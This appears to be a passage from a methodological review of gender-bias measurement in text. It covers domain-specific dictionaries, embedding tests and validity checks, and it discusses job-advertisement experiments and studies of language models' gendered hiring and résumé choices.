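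It would also help to have several people write lists in each language, as España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño did for flowers and insects. Researchers could then check whether a difference between languages is larger than the variation between lists within one language. The gender tests described here do not allow this comparison because they use only one set of words or sentences per language. Collecting more sets would take considerable effort. In the pilot for CA-WEAT, five of the 14 volunteers did not finish their lists.

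## Dictionaries and embeddings built for one domain or community

Speakers of the same language can use a word in different ways. In a novel "vice" usually means wickedness, but in a company's annual report it is usually part of "vice-president". Researchers can deal with this by building a dictionary or embedding for one domain, such as annual reports, court opinions or a single online forum. Seaborn and colleagues called for more such resources, although one of the dictionaries that had misled them was itself domain-specific, built for job advertisements.

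Finance researchers met the same problem years earlier. They also had an advantage, because they could check their word lists against share prices.

### "Negative" words in annual reports

Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, examined 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Earlier researchers had often measured the tone of business texts with the negative words in a Harvard dictionary made for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald judged that 73.8% of this list's matches in the reports were words not normally negative in finance, such as "tax", "costs", "capital", "liability" and "vice".

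Words like "tax" occur in nearly every report, so they mostly add noise. "Mine" is a bigger problem, because a researcher using the list could mistake a mining company for a pessimistic one. The word made up over a quarter of the "negative" words in one report by Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Cancer" causes the same problem for drug companies. Gender dictionaries can also misread words this way, as in the earlier example of voice commands about warm weather.

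To build a better list, Loughran and McDonald looked at every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports and considered how financial writers most likely use it. Their list had 2,337 negative words, including related forms. About half were also on the Harvard list, and the new ones included "litigation", "restated" and "felony".

They then compared both lists with share prices in the days after each filing. When they sorted companies into five groups by the proportion of Harvard words in their reports, they found no pattern. When they used the finance list, companies with more negative reports clearly did worse. The effect was tiny (a correlation of −0.021, against −0.004 for the Harvard list), but the share-price comparison is better evidence than the 73.8%, which depends on the two researchers' opinion of which words are negative.

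A later paper by Loughran and McDonald, *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), found similar faults in Diction, another general-purpose tool. They estimated that 83% of the words Diction counted as optimistic in annual reports, and 70% of those it counted as pessimistic, were probably misclassified. "Not" and "no" alone made up over 45% of the pessimistic matches.

A new dictionary was not the only remedy, however. The 2011 paper also tried giving less weight to common words. If word $i$ occurs $tf$ times in report $j$, the average word in that report occurs $a_j$ times, and $df_i$ of the $N$ reports contain the word, its weight is:

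$$w_{i,j}=\frac{1+\log tf}{1+\log a_j}\,\log\frac{N}{df_i}$$

"Loss" appears in more than 90% of the reports, so the last factor is about 0.1 and the word gets little weight. With these weights, the Harvard list and the finance list generally gave similar results.

This would help less with short conversations. "Kind" occurs 3,801 times in ReDial's 11,348 conversations about films, and "adorable" 24 times. If every occurrence were in a different conversation, the last factor would be about 1.1 for "kind" and 6.2 for "adorable". "Kind" would then contribute about 28 times as much to the feminine total as "adorable", instead of 158 times. That is a big improvement, but "kind", which usually means "type", would still dominate the score.

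### Learning a dictionary from a community's own text

Reading every common word takes a long time, and outsiders may not understand a community's slang. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, automated most of the work for sentiment. Their method, SentProp, starts with about ten positive and ten negative seed words and works as follows:

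1. Train an embedding on the community's own text. Hamilton and colleagues counted which words occur within four words of each other more often than chance would predict, then compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word.
2. Link each word to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. The link between words $i$ and $j$ has the weight $\arccos(-\cos(w_i,w_j))$, which is largest for the most similar words.
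3. Start at the positive seeds and walk at random along the links, favouring those with more weight. Words that the walk reaches often get a high positive score.
4. Do the same from the negative seeds and combine the two scores.
5. Repeat the process 50 times with seven randomly chosen seeds from each list, to see how much each word's score depends on the choice of seeds.

The program calculates the result of the random walk by updating a list of scores $p$ until it stops changing:

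$$p^{(t+1)}=\beta\,T\,p^{(t)}+(1-\beta)\,s$$

Here $T$ contains the scaled link weights, and $s$ gives equal weight to each seed and none to other words. A larger $\beta$ gives a word's neighbours more influence on its score and the seeds less. If "soft" scores 0.0003 from the positive seeds and 0.0001 from the negative ones, its combined score is 0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.0001) = 0.75, so it leans positive.

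Hamilton and colleagues tested SentProp by trying to recreate handmade dictionaries, including Loughran and McDonald's finance list. Using about 20 million words of company filings, SentProp ranked a positive word above a negative one about 92% of the time. A simpler method that only counted how often words occur near the seed words did so 86% of the time.

They then made separate dictionaries for 250 communities on Reddit. "Soft" was positive in a forum on women's perspectives and negative in one about sports. "Crazy" and "insane" were negative in the women's forum but not in the sports forum. They had no existing dictionaries for these communities to check the results against.

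Members of the women's forum and r/TheRedPill, a men's forum hostile to feminism, often attack each other, yet the two forums' sentiment scores agreed better (a rank correlation of 0.58) than those of the women's forum and the sports forum (0.41). The topic of discussion seems to have affected the sentiment of these words more than which side people were on, though this comparison covers only three forums.

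Replacing the seeds with words such as "she" and "he" would turn SentProp into a way of finding gendered words. The results would need more checking than the sentiment scores, because a random walk from "mother" could reach "school" or "dinner" through their association with family life. Someone who knows the field also still has to choose the seeds. For finance, Hamilton and colleagues used different ones, such as "profit" and "litigation".

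### Standard lists in unfamiliar text

Before building a new word list, a researcher can check how badly the standard lists fail. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) ran five WEAT tests on embeddings trained on news, Twitter posts, biomedical papers from PubMed, and GAP, a small set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In the table of effect sizes, a positive number means the first category is closer to words for men. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

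| Test | News | Twitter | PubMed | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or family | 1.37 | 1.31 | 0.67* | 1.44 |
| Mathematics or arts | 1.02 | 0.65* | −1.20* | 1.04* |
| Science or arts | 1.25 | 0.74* | −0.37* | 0.71* |
| Intelligence or appearance | 0.98 | 0.37* | 0.36* | −0.64* |
| Strength or weakness | 0.89 | 0.20* | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Chaloner and Maldonado concluded that PubMed had the least gender bias. But its effect size for mathematics, −1.20, is large and shows a link with women. The result was insignificant only because they used a one-sided test for a link with men. The p-value was 0.9966, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.003.

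Even so, PubMed's authors probably don't associate mathematics with women. The mathematics list includes "calculus", which is also a medical term for a kidney stone. The arts list includes "novel", which scientists use to mean "new", and "literature", which they use for earlier research. Chaloner and Maldonado did not test whether these other meanings explain the score, but the ambiguity makes it hard to interpret.

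GAP's embedding contained only 7,400 words. It lacked 21 of the 25 intelligence words and 18 of the 25 appearance words, so the test using those lists compared four words with seven.

Court opinions typically give a person's full name once and then use the surname, so first names are a poor way to tell men from women. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, studied more than 12 million American opinions and added lists of gender-marked words and judges' first names. They also took steps to distinguish a judge called Virginia from the state.

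The standard test nevertheless worked well. With Caliskan and colleagues' original first names, it gave an effect size of 1.75 for the link between men and careers, almost the same as the 1.81 they had found in ordinary web text.

Sentiment was more complicated. Matthews and colleagues compared three pairs of word lists: general pleasant and unpleasant words, words that are positive or negative in court opinions, and words for granting or denying a request to the court. A positive number means men are closer to the favourable words.

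| Words for men and women | Pleasant or unpleasant | Positive or negative in law | Grant or deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-marked words | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Judges' first names | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| Caliskan and colleagues' first names | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.51 |

Matthews and colleagues concluded that general sentiment favoured women while legal outcomes favoured men. The result for legal outcomes is consistent, but general sentiment favoured women with only two of the three lists. The scores also do not show that courts refuse women's requests more often. A judge's name may appear near "grant" because the judge made the decision, and men and women may be involved in different kinds of cases.

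Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, had less success with a standard list, Caliskan and colleagues' career words, such as "salary" and "executive". Using 6.7 million decisions by American state courts, the paper found that these words leaned towards men by only 0.03, less than half the standard deviation for common words (0.074). When only some of them were used, they leaned slightly towards women.

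The two legal studies, which seem to contradict each other, measured different things. Baker Gillis looked at career words alone, whereas Matthews and colleagues compared career words with family words and reported an effect size rather than the raw gap. Baker Gillis's gender list also included words such as "daughter" and "nephew" instead of first names. The weak result therefore doesn't prove that the career words were unsuitable for court opinions.

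### Finding a domain's own gendered words

Other researchers took their words from the texts they studied. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, collected 15,917 articles from celebrity magazines and 283,973 student reviews of computer science professors in the United States. They labelled each text with the gender of the person it was about, mainly by counting pronouns, then removed texts at random until there were equal numbers about women and men.

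If a word has nothing to do with gender, about half of its occurrences should now be in texts about women. Chang and McKeown calculated how unlikely the actual split was for each word. They used a strict threshold because they were testing thousands of words, some of which would otherwise have passed by chance. More than 500 words qualified in the celebrity articles and more than 200 in the reviews:

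| Texts | More common in texts about women | More common in texts about men |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news | gown, hair, pregnancy, husband | film, director, misconduct, wife |
| Reviews of professors | email, caring, rude, disorganized | brilliant, arrogant, joke, ramble |

A general list of agentic and communal words would probably not include "gown" or "email". It might also miss that students called women "rude" and "disorganized" more often, since neither word fits the stereotype of women as caring.

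A general word list can mislead when it includes "husband." A program that counts gender-marked words will treat it as masculine, but an article may mention many husbands without being about any of them. In celebrity news, the word appears more in articles about women. In the court decisions Baker Gillis studied, it was the word most strongly associated with sentences about women, apart from feminine pronouns.

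These word lists do not show why the differences exist. Women and men may teach different courses, which could affect how often students write "challenging". The calculation also counts words rather than professors, so one man with hundreds of reviews could strongly affect the result for "ramble".

Baker Gillis applied a similar method to the court decisions, comparing sentences about men with sentences about women and keeping the 250 words most strongly associated with each. The words, which were grouped by topic, included "unchaste", "lewd", "seduced" and "feeble" for women, and "foreman", "contractor" and "drunk" for men. A modern general list would probably leave out "unchaste", though the word is useful evidence of how American courts once described women.

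Slang is even harder for outsiders to anticipate. Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, trained an embedding on 2.8 million comments from r/TheRedPill. They wanted words that were both common in the forum and strongly linked to one gender, so they multiplied the two properties. In a vocabulary $V$, a word $w$ with frequency rank $R(w)$ and bias $B(w)$ has the score:

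$$\mathrm{Sal}(w)=\left(1-\frac{R(w)-1}{|V|-1}\right)\frac{B(w)}{\max B}$$

So the most biased word in the forum would score only about 0.5 if it ranked halfway down by frequency. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues kept 216 words for women and 194 for men, and grouped those with similar meanings.

The words for women included "ons", short for "one-night stand", and "plate", which members use for a person they see only for sex. A general dictionary would either leave out "plate" or treat it as crockery. The words for men included the insult "cuck". Across all the groups of words, the most common topics were relationships, especially sexual ones, and appearance for women, and personal names, power and violence for men.

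The researchers stress that a person still has to interpret the results. Their program rated the group of words around "casual" as positive, but members used these words to discuss having casual relationships with as many women as possible.

### Testing words with the score that chose them

Chaloner and Maldonado also looked for new gendered words. They sorted the vocabulary of each embedding into clusters of similar words, then listed the words in each cluster that were closest to men and to women. One cluster from the news embedding had "juicy steaks" on the male side and "champagne truffles" on the female side. Other clusters contained little more than the names of male and female basketball players.

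They then ran WEAT on the new lists, and every cluster was significant. The average effect size was between 1.67 and 1.89, close to the maximum of 2.

But the high effect sizes were almost inevitable, because the words were chosen with the same score that WEAT uses. Even if the scores in a cluster were pure noise, following a bell curve around zero, comparing the highest fifth of the words with the lowest fifth would give an effect size of about 1.90. The high values are therefore no evidence that the gender associations are real, though they don't show that the associations are false.

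Baker Gillis's test has a milder form of this problem. All the new employment words came from the 250 that leaned most towards men, so the list could not include any job that courts associated with women. The new employment words leaned towards men by 0.19 and the family words towards women by 0.22, or about 2.5 and 3 standard deviations from the average. These leanings are much stronger than the 0.03 from Caliskan and colleagues' list, but Baker Gillis also changed the list of words for men and women, which makes it harder to tell how much the new employment words improved the result.

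To check their clusters, Chang and McKeown showed people four words from one cluster and one random word, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 53% of the time for celebrity news and 49% for the reviews, compared with 20% for guessing. So the clusters make some sense to people, but Chang and McKeown didn't ask whether the words in them seemed gendered.

### How to build and check a domain dictionary

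Together, these studies suggest a procedure for building a good domain dictionary, though none of them does everything one needs. The example here is a dictionary for voice assistants.

The researcher should first collect commands from many people, homes and situations. MASSIVE alone, with its 200 original prompts, would be too narrow. Before looking at any words, the researcher should set aside part of the collection for testing.

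Candidate words can come from general dictionaries, from statistical comparisons like Chang and McKeown's, and from an embedding if there is enough text to train one. Using more than one source helps. For example, the AVA list can be used to flag misleading words, but not to find gendered words missing from the two dictionaries it is based on.

Next, someone has to read each candidate word in context, perhaps in 50 randomly chosen commands. If 48 of the 50 commands containing "warm" are about the weather, the word should not be in the dictionary. If a word's uses are split more evenly between two meanings, the dictionary could include a phrase instead, such as "warm person".

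People who know the setting should then rate the remaining words without seeing the labels from earlier dictionaries. It is best to ask them separately what a word means and whether they associate it with women or men. Members of r/TheRedPill can best explain what "plate" means, but they are poor judges of whether it demeans women. The researcher should publish the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

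The last step is to test the dictionary on the text set aside at the start. The two figures to measure are precision, the share of matches that are gendered, and recall, the share of all gendered language that the dictionary finds. Checking 100 matches gives a rough estimate of precision. If 80 of them are correct, the true figure is probably between about 71% and 87%. Recall takes more work because someone also has to read commands in which the dictionary found nothing.

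### What specialisation costs

Small domains may not have enough text to train an embedding. Seaborn and colleagues did not train one because they thought their domains were too small. Their view seems reasonable, since Hamilton and colleagues designed SentProp for small collections and still used about 20 million words, roughly 15 times as many as ReDial has. With that amount of ordinary English, SentProp ranked positive words above negative ones 84% of the time, compared with 91% when it used an embedding trained on about 100 billion words of news.

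The choice of embedding algorithm matters more when there is little text. When Hamilton and colleagues replaced their embedding with word2vec, a popular alternative, on its default settings, SentProp's performance fell by more than 40%. Baker Gillis, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, and Chang and McKeown all used word2vec.

Researchers can at least measure the instability. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues trained four new embeddings, each on a random half of the comments, and compared the main topics associated with women and with men. The average overlap with the original topics was 0.83, where 1 is complete overlap. This suggests that broad topics such as "appearance" are fairly stable, but individual words could vary more. The team also had about 150 million words, far more than most small communities produce. With less text, counting words is safer and doesn't require an embedding.

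Specialised tools also make domains harder to compare. If 3% of the words in medical papers are feminine according to one dictionary, and 5% of the words in court opinions are feminine according to another, the difference may come from the dictionaries. Researchers often address this by expressing each score in standard deviations for its own domain. That shows which words are unusual within a domain, but it can hide a real difference if gender affects the whole vocabulary more strongly in one domain than in another.

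Using the same words everywhere doesn't fully solve this, as the "calculus" example showed, but it works better within a single domain. In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) measured how strongly individual appeal judges associate men with careers and women with families in their written opinions. These judges all write the same kind of document, so differences in vocabulary matter less. Across domains, a researcher could report results from a shared list and a local list separately, as with lists for several languages.

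The most serious objection is that a list learned from biased text may adopt that text's habits as the norm. A program that learns from r/TheRedPill that "plate" is a feminine word can recognise other texts that talk about women in the same way, but it cannot identify this way of talking as unusual or degrading. A researcher needs a comparison with other communities, or a person willing to judge, to establish that.

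Baker Gillis made new word lists for each five-year period of court decisions over the past century and found that bias declined as more women took paid jobs. Using new lists avoids judging old decisions by modern vocabulary, but it can also hide change because the words change along with the courts. It would be worth repeating the analysis with one fixed list to see whether the decline remains.

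### Models that read the whole sentence

Many of these problems arise because a dictionary, or an older embedding, treats a word the same way wherever it occurs. Before training, Matthews and colleagues had to join the Latin phrase "pro hac vice" ("for this time only") into a single unit so that its last word wouldn't be mixed up with other uses of "vice". They note that contextual embeddings, which take the surrounding words into account, don't need this step. A chat model could also judge whether "warm" in a particular command describes a person or the weather.

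For common words with several meanings, this is probably a better solution than a new dictionary for every domain. In Wan and Chang's test on biographies, a trained classifier was far more accurate than matching words from a list. But a model trained on little of a community's slang may still interpret "plate" as crockery. And even when the model correctly identifies "warm" as describing a person, somebody still has to decide whether warmth counts as feminine. Leaving that decision to the model means relying on associations from its training data, which may include the biases the researcher wants to measure.

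A dictionary is also easier to inspect than a model. Anyone can see that a list includes "dog" and object to it, but it may be unclear why a model assigned a label, and the reason may change with the next version.

Dictionaries and language models can be used together. Seaborn and colleagues' dictionaries found 16,697 matches in ReDial, about 1% of its words. A model could read the sentence around each match and discard the irrelevant ones, while people check a sample of its decisions. This would remove most uses of "kind" to mean "type" without deleting the word from the dictionary. It would miss gendered language that contains no listed word, so the model would also need to read some of the conversations without matches.

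## Whether gendered-word scores predict judgements and behaviour

A dictionary built for one domain can avoid obvious errors, such as counting "what kind of music?" as feminine, and still measure gender bias poorly. To test it, researchers have to compare its scores with something outside the text, as Loughran and McDonald did with share prices. Job advertisements are well suited to such a test for gender because Gaucher and colleagues made their dictionary for these advertisements and researchers can observe who responds.

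### Kinds of validity

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) applies a checklist from the social sciences to measures of bias. Two of its eight criteria concern reliability, and the other six are kinds of validity. The last column of the table gives an invented example of each criterion for a job-advertisement dictionary.

| Kind of validity | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
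| Face | The measure passes basic sanity checks | An advertisement for a "dominant, competitive leader" scores as masculine |
| Content | It reflects the theory of what it measures | The list covers all the main stereotypes of men, not just aggression |
| Convergent | It agrees with other credible measures of the same thing | Readers also find high-scoring advertisements masculine |
| Predictive | It predicts credible measures of related things | Fewer women apply when the score is high |
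| Hypothesis | It helps to answer scientific questions | Researchers can use it to compare engineering with nursing |
| Consequential | Its use has good effects | Employers who edit their advertisements with it hire more fairly |

A dictionary can have one kind of validity without another. Readers may agree that an advertisement sounds masculine and apply for the job anyway.

Bommasani and Liang tested convergent validity by comparing two ways of measuring how strongly Wikipedia links eight occupations with women or men. In one, people read passages and judged the link. In the other, a program looked for words from lists of female and male words within three sentences. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. "Businessman" and "businesswoman" were easy cases, but the other six occupations also came out in nearly the same order. But the program underestimated some links. On a scale from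 −0.5 (always male) to 0.5 (always female), people put nurses at 0.37 and the program at 0.10.

Bommasani and Liang tested predictive validity by comparing embedding scores for 104 occupations with American employment figures from 2010. Caliskan and colleagues' measure correlated at 0.51 with the share of women in each job, while Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure correlated at only 0.05. They suspected that the weak measures failed because they use principal component analysis, whereas the better ones take averages. A measure can therefore predict badly because of its formula, even if its word list is good.

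Some correlations were higher when Bommasani and Liang compared averages for each decade of the twentieth century, reaching 0.83 for their own measure. But this gives only ten data points, and any two things that changed steadily over the century would correlate. Employment is also an imperfect standard for bias, since a score that matched it perfectly would just measure employment. Bommasani and Liang argue that researchers must state what they would count as unbiased, such as an equal link with both genders or the real share of women in a job.

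### Experiments on wording and job appeal

Gaucher and colleagues first tested whether their dictionary could distinguish male-dominated fields from female-dominated ones. In 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for jobs such as plumber and engineer, and 0.70% for jobs such as nurse and bookkeeper. In 3,640 advertisements for student placements, the figures were 1.12% and 0.91%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the larger is less than one extra masculine word in a 300-word advertisement.

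The frequency of feminine words did not differ significantly in either sample. Gaucher and colleagues took this as support for social dominance theory, which holds that institutions help keep lower-status groups out of higher-status groups' positions. On this view, masculine wording keeps women out of engineering, but nothing comparable is needed to keep men out of nursing. A rival theory, that wording simply reflects who does the job, predicts more feminine words in advertisements for nurses.

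The feminine list may also be flawed. If "support" often means technical support in advertisements for programmers, counting it as feminine would inflate those advertisements' feminine scores and could hide a real difference.

Gaucher and colleagues then ran three experiments with psychology students. They wrote short advertisements for six jobs, each in a masculine and a feminine version. The masculine version of the nursing advertisement offered "superior medical treatment", and the feminine version offered care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients". In the first two experiments, each student read six advertisements, three of each kind. In the third, each woman read only one, for a job as an estate agent. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

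| Participants | Measure | Masculine wording | Feminine wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 women and 15 men | Estimated share of women in the job | 43% | 49% |
| 63 women | Appeal of the job (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| 33 men | Appeal of the job (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 4.22* |
| 118 women | Appeal of the job (1 to 7) | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| The same 118 women | Sense of belonging (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| The same 118 women | Confidence in their own skill (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.99* |

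In the third experiment, the gap in appeal was about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The women's sense of belonging explained part of it, but their confidence in their skill did not. When the researchers asked students in the first two experiments what had influenced them, nobody mentioned the wording.

These results are good evidence that listed words can affect readers. They are weaker evidence about real advertisements, because the difference in masculine words between the masculine and feminine versions was about 30 times the difference between real advertisements for male- and female-dominated jobs. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions, or about six to ten words in each short text.

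The experiments also had no neutral version, so they can't show whether masculine words put women off or feminine words attracted them. Several words changed at once, so the experiments tested the dictionary as a whole and did not validate each entry. For example, "superior" might have had a strong effect and "determined" none.

### Do real applicants respond?

In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho (2023) found that the wording of job advertisements had negligible effects on what job seekers did. They concluded that small changes to this wording matter little for gender equality in practice.

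MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* describes a first study of 487,000 job seekers and 296,000 American job postings over two years. The researchers gave each posting a femininity score using stereotyped words from earlier studies, such as "helpful" and "aggressive". When the score rose by one standard deviation (0.005), the probability that a woman rather than a man would inquire rose by 0.3%.

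If the score is a share of words, one standard deviation equals one extra feminine word in a 200-word posting. Gaucher and colleagues' feminine versions contained 6.9% feminine words, which would be almost 14 standard deviations above a posting with none. The two studies may therefore be compatible, since wording could matter when the contrast is extreme but hardly matter across the range employers normally use.

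Castilla and Rho's second study is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments because it used deliberately gendered wording. They surveyed 2,500 job seekers and offered them a link to a part-time job as a research assistant. About 1,500 clicked and saw a randomly assigned job description, which was feminine (including "supportive" and "sensitive"), masculine (including "assertive" and "outspoken") or neutral. The recruiter was named John or Jennifer, or was unnamed. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on whether women applied.

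The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If half of those who clicked were women, about 250 women saw each description. If about half of them applied, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to nine percentage points between two descriptions. The result is also less informative about women deciding whether to look at an engineering job, because the participants had already shown interest by clicking and research assistance is not a strongly male field.

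Even so, Castilla and Rho's evidence should count for more than the student ratings in predicting who applies. It involves real job seekers and far larger samples, and their experiment included a neutral version, which the earlier experiments lacked. An employer who replaces "determined" with "committed" should not expect many more women to apply.

Wording that specifies gender may have different effects from trait words such as "assertive". Gaucher and colleagues describe experiments from 1973 in which Bem and Bem varied whether advertisements for traditionally male jobs, such as lineman, referred to men, to both sexes or to women. Women were more interested when the text referred to both sexes, and most interested when it referred to women. More recently, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle ran a randomised trial of gender-fair language in recruitment. They concluded that changing three characters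 can meaningfully enlarge the pool of applicants if job seekers' existing beliefs allow it. A dictionary of trait words would not detect these changes.

### Language models as recruiters and job seekers

Employers now also use language models to match people with jobs, so a word list could be useful if it predicted the models' decisions, even if it predicted little about applicants. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They used 20 agentic and 20 communal job postings, which they drafted with another model and checked against Gaucher and colleagues' word lists.

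As recruiters, the models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate described only by gender. As job seekers, they took on a male or female identity and rated their interest in the job.

| Role of the model | Gender | Agentic postings | Communal postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Recruiter | Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Job seeker | Woman | 8.35 | 8.47 |
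| Job seeker | Man | 8.46 | 8.22 |

Women's recruiter scores were 0.42 points higher than men's with communal postings and only 0.13 points lower with agentic ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret the scores as a penalty for women under agentic wording, but the models may mainly have favoured women for communal jobs. Again, there was no neutral version for comparison, so it is unclear which interpretation is right.

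The change was statistically significant for women and not for men, but that does not prove that the two changes differ. The gap between them, about 0.55 points, is more relevant, but the researchers did not report a test of it.

It is also unclear whether the models responded to the wording or to the job. The agentic postings had titles such as "Senior Sales Strategist", while the communal ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator". When the researchers hid the titles, the difference for women was still 0.69 points, and when they showed only the titles, it was not significant. They concluded that the descriptions cause the effect. But a description that mentions market signals and clients still reveals that the job is in sales. Gaucher and colleagues avoided this problem by writing two versions of an advertisement for the same job.

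The effect on women largely disappeared when the models acted as job seekers, although the postings, and so their scores, were the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that judging another person encourages stereotyping, and that safety training may suppress it more when a model answers as a woman or a man. The human experiments had asked women how appealing they found a job, which is closer to the job-seeker role, so the models failed to reproduce the human result in the role where it would be most expected. The researchers warn against using the models' answers to predict human behaviour.

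Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, instead used 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job site. For each one, a model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X and Ms. X. Some models' choices depended so heavily on the order of the names that they could not be used to test a word list. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, but 99.9% of the time when the researchers reversed the order. Llama 3.1 chose her 41% of the time in both orders, so the researchers used it for their detailed analysis.

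They then scored the advertisements with LIWC, the general-purpose word-counting tool. Llama 3.1's probability of choosing the woman rose by 1.2 percentage points when words about communication increased by one standard deviation, and fell by 0.6 points when words about power did. These effects fit the usual division into communal and agentic words, but they are small. Explicit references to women had a larger effect, 4.1 points.

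The researchers also identified the individual words that made Llama 3.1 more likely to choose the woman, and compared them with words associated with a higher share of female applicants on another job site. Across 1,594 words, the correlation was only 0.16. A dictionary that predicts a model's choices well may therefore predict people's behaviour poorly.

### What a null result from a list can show

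Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, used word lists to look for bias in résumés written by language models. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 the details of 30 real job seekers and asked for résumés in German. For each job seeker, they varied only the name, using 20 male and 20 female names, so each model wrote 1,200 résumés. Using German lists of agentic and communal words, they found no consistent difference between women's and men's résumés.

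But the researchers found a difference after they deleted the names and merged masculine and feminine job titles. They trained a classifier to predict the gender of the original name. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the classifier was right 83% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini and 67% for the middle-sized Qwen model.

The most useful clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, the masculine and feminine equivalents, more for men. The researchers merged these two words into one form but kept it separate from *Fachkraft*, so the clue may partly come from the models' ordinary use of *Fachmann* for men. Converting all three words to *Fachkraft* would have removed this clue, though perhaps not others.

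The classifier was a simple one that used word frequencies and kept, on average, about five words for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Gemini. It succeeded where using the published lists had found nothing because it learned from the résumés which words to count.

The lists may still have given the right answer. *Fachkraft* is neither more caring nor less assertive than *Fachmann*, so the models may really have described women and men as equally agentic. The null result is evidence only about those stereotypes, not about other gender differences in the résumés. The classifier's success does not show that the résumés would harm women, because that depends on how an employer's system uses the words, as Leininger and colleagues point out.

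A list can also miss a stereotype it was designed to detect. Suppose men's résumés contain ten agentic expressions on average and women's contain eight, which is 20% fewer. If a list detects only 30% of these expressions and adds four false matches to every résumé, its average counts will be 7.0 for men and 6.4 for women. The gap shrinks to about 9%, which could easily be indistinguishable from noise in a small sample.

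Word matching can fail badly. In Wan and Chang's test on biographies, it did no better than guessing and far worse than a trained classifier. Cryan and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes*, that trained classifiers were more accurate than even an updated word list. Both comparisons used English, so they don't show how accurate the German lists were.

Researchers can make a null result more informative by first checking whether the word list detects a known difference. They could rewrite 100 of the résumés to sound more assertive, have readers confirm that they do, and see whether the list detects the change. If it does, a null result on the original résumés is fair evidence that any difference is smaller than the one introduced; otherwise, the null result means very little.

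The same caution applies to null results about behaviour. If masculine wording does not change who applies, either job seekers don't care about it or they don't read the chosen words as masculine. Asking them how many women they expect to work in the job, as Gaucher and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

### General and specialised lists on the same outcome

None of the studies described here directly compares a general gender dictionary with a domain-specific one on the same outcome. Gaucher and colleagues tested only their own list, and Castilla and Rho combined words from earlier studies into one score.

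Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi come closest, because they related Llama 3.1's choices both to LIWC categories and to 37 groups of skills learned from advertisements on the same job site. Some of the skill groups had much larger effects than the LIWC categories. For example, the model was 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement asked for skills in career counselling.

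But the two sets of figures are not comparable. The career counselling figure compares advertisements that mention the skill with those that don't, while the LIWC figures show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a category. Unlike the LIWC analysis, the skills analysis controlled for education, experience and other features of the job. Career counselling is also a kind of work, so its effect may reflect stereotypes about occupations more than gendered wording.

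Individual words chosen for their link with Llama 3.1's decisions explained about half the variation in its choices in advertisements set aside for testing. The researchers reported no such figure for LIWC. The chosen words included names of software and other clues to the occupation, so the result doesn't show that a specialised list of agentic and communal words would do as well.

A fair comparison would score the same advertisements with both dictionaries and use each score to predict the share of women among the applicants. It would compare advertisements for the same occupation, because otherwise a dictionary could do well just because its words distinguish nursing jobs from others. The researchers would then check the predictions on advertisements from employers whose data they had not used. Records like those in Castilla and Rho's first study, which link postings to the people who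 inquired, would suit this test. But Castilla and Rho found so little effect of wording that even the better dictionary might barely predict that share.
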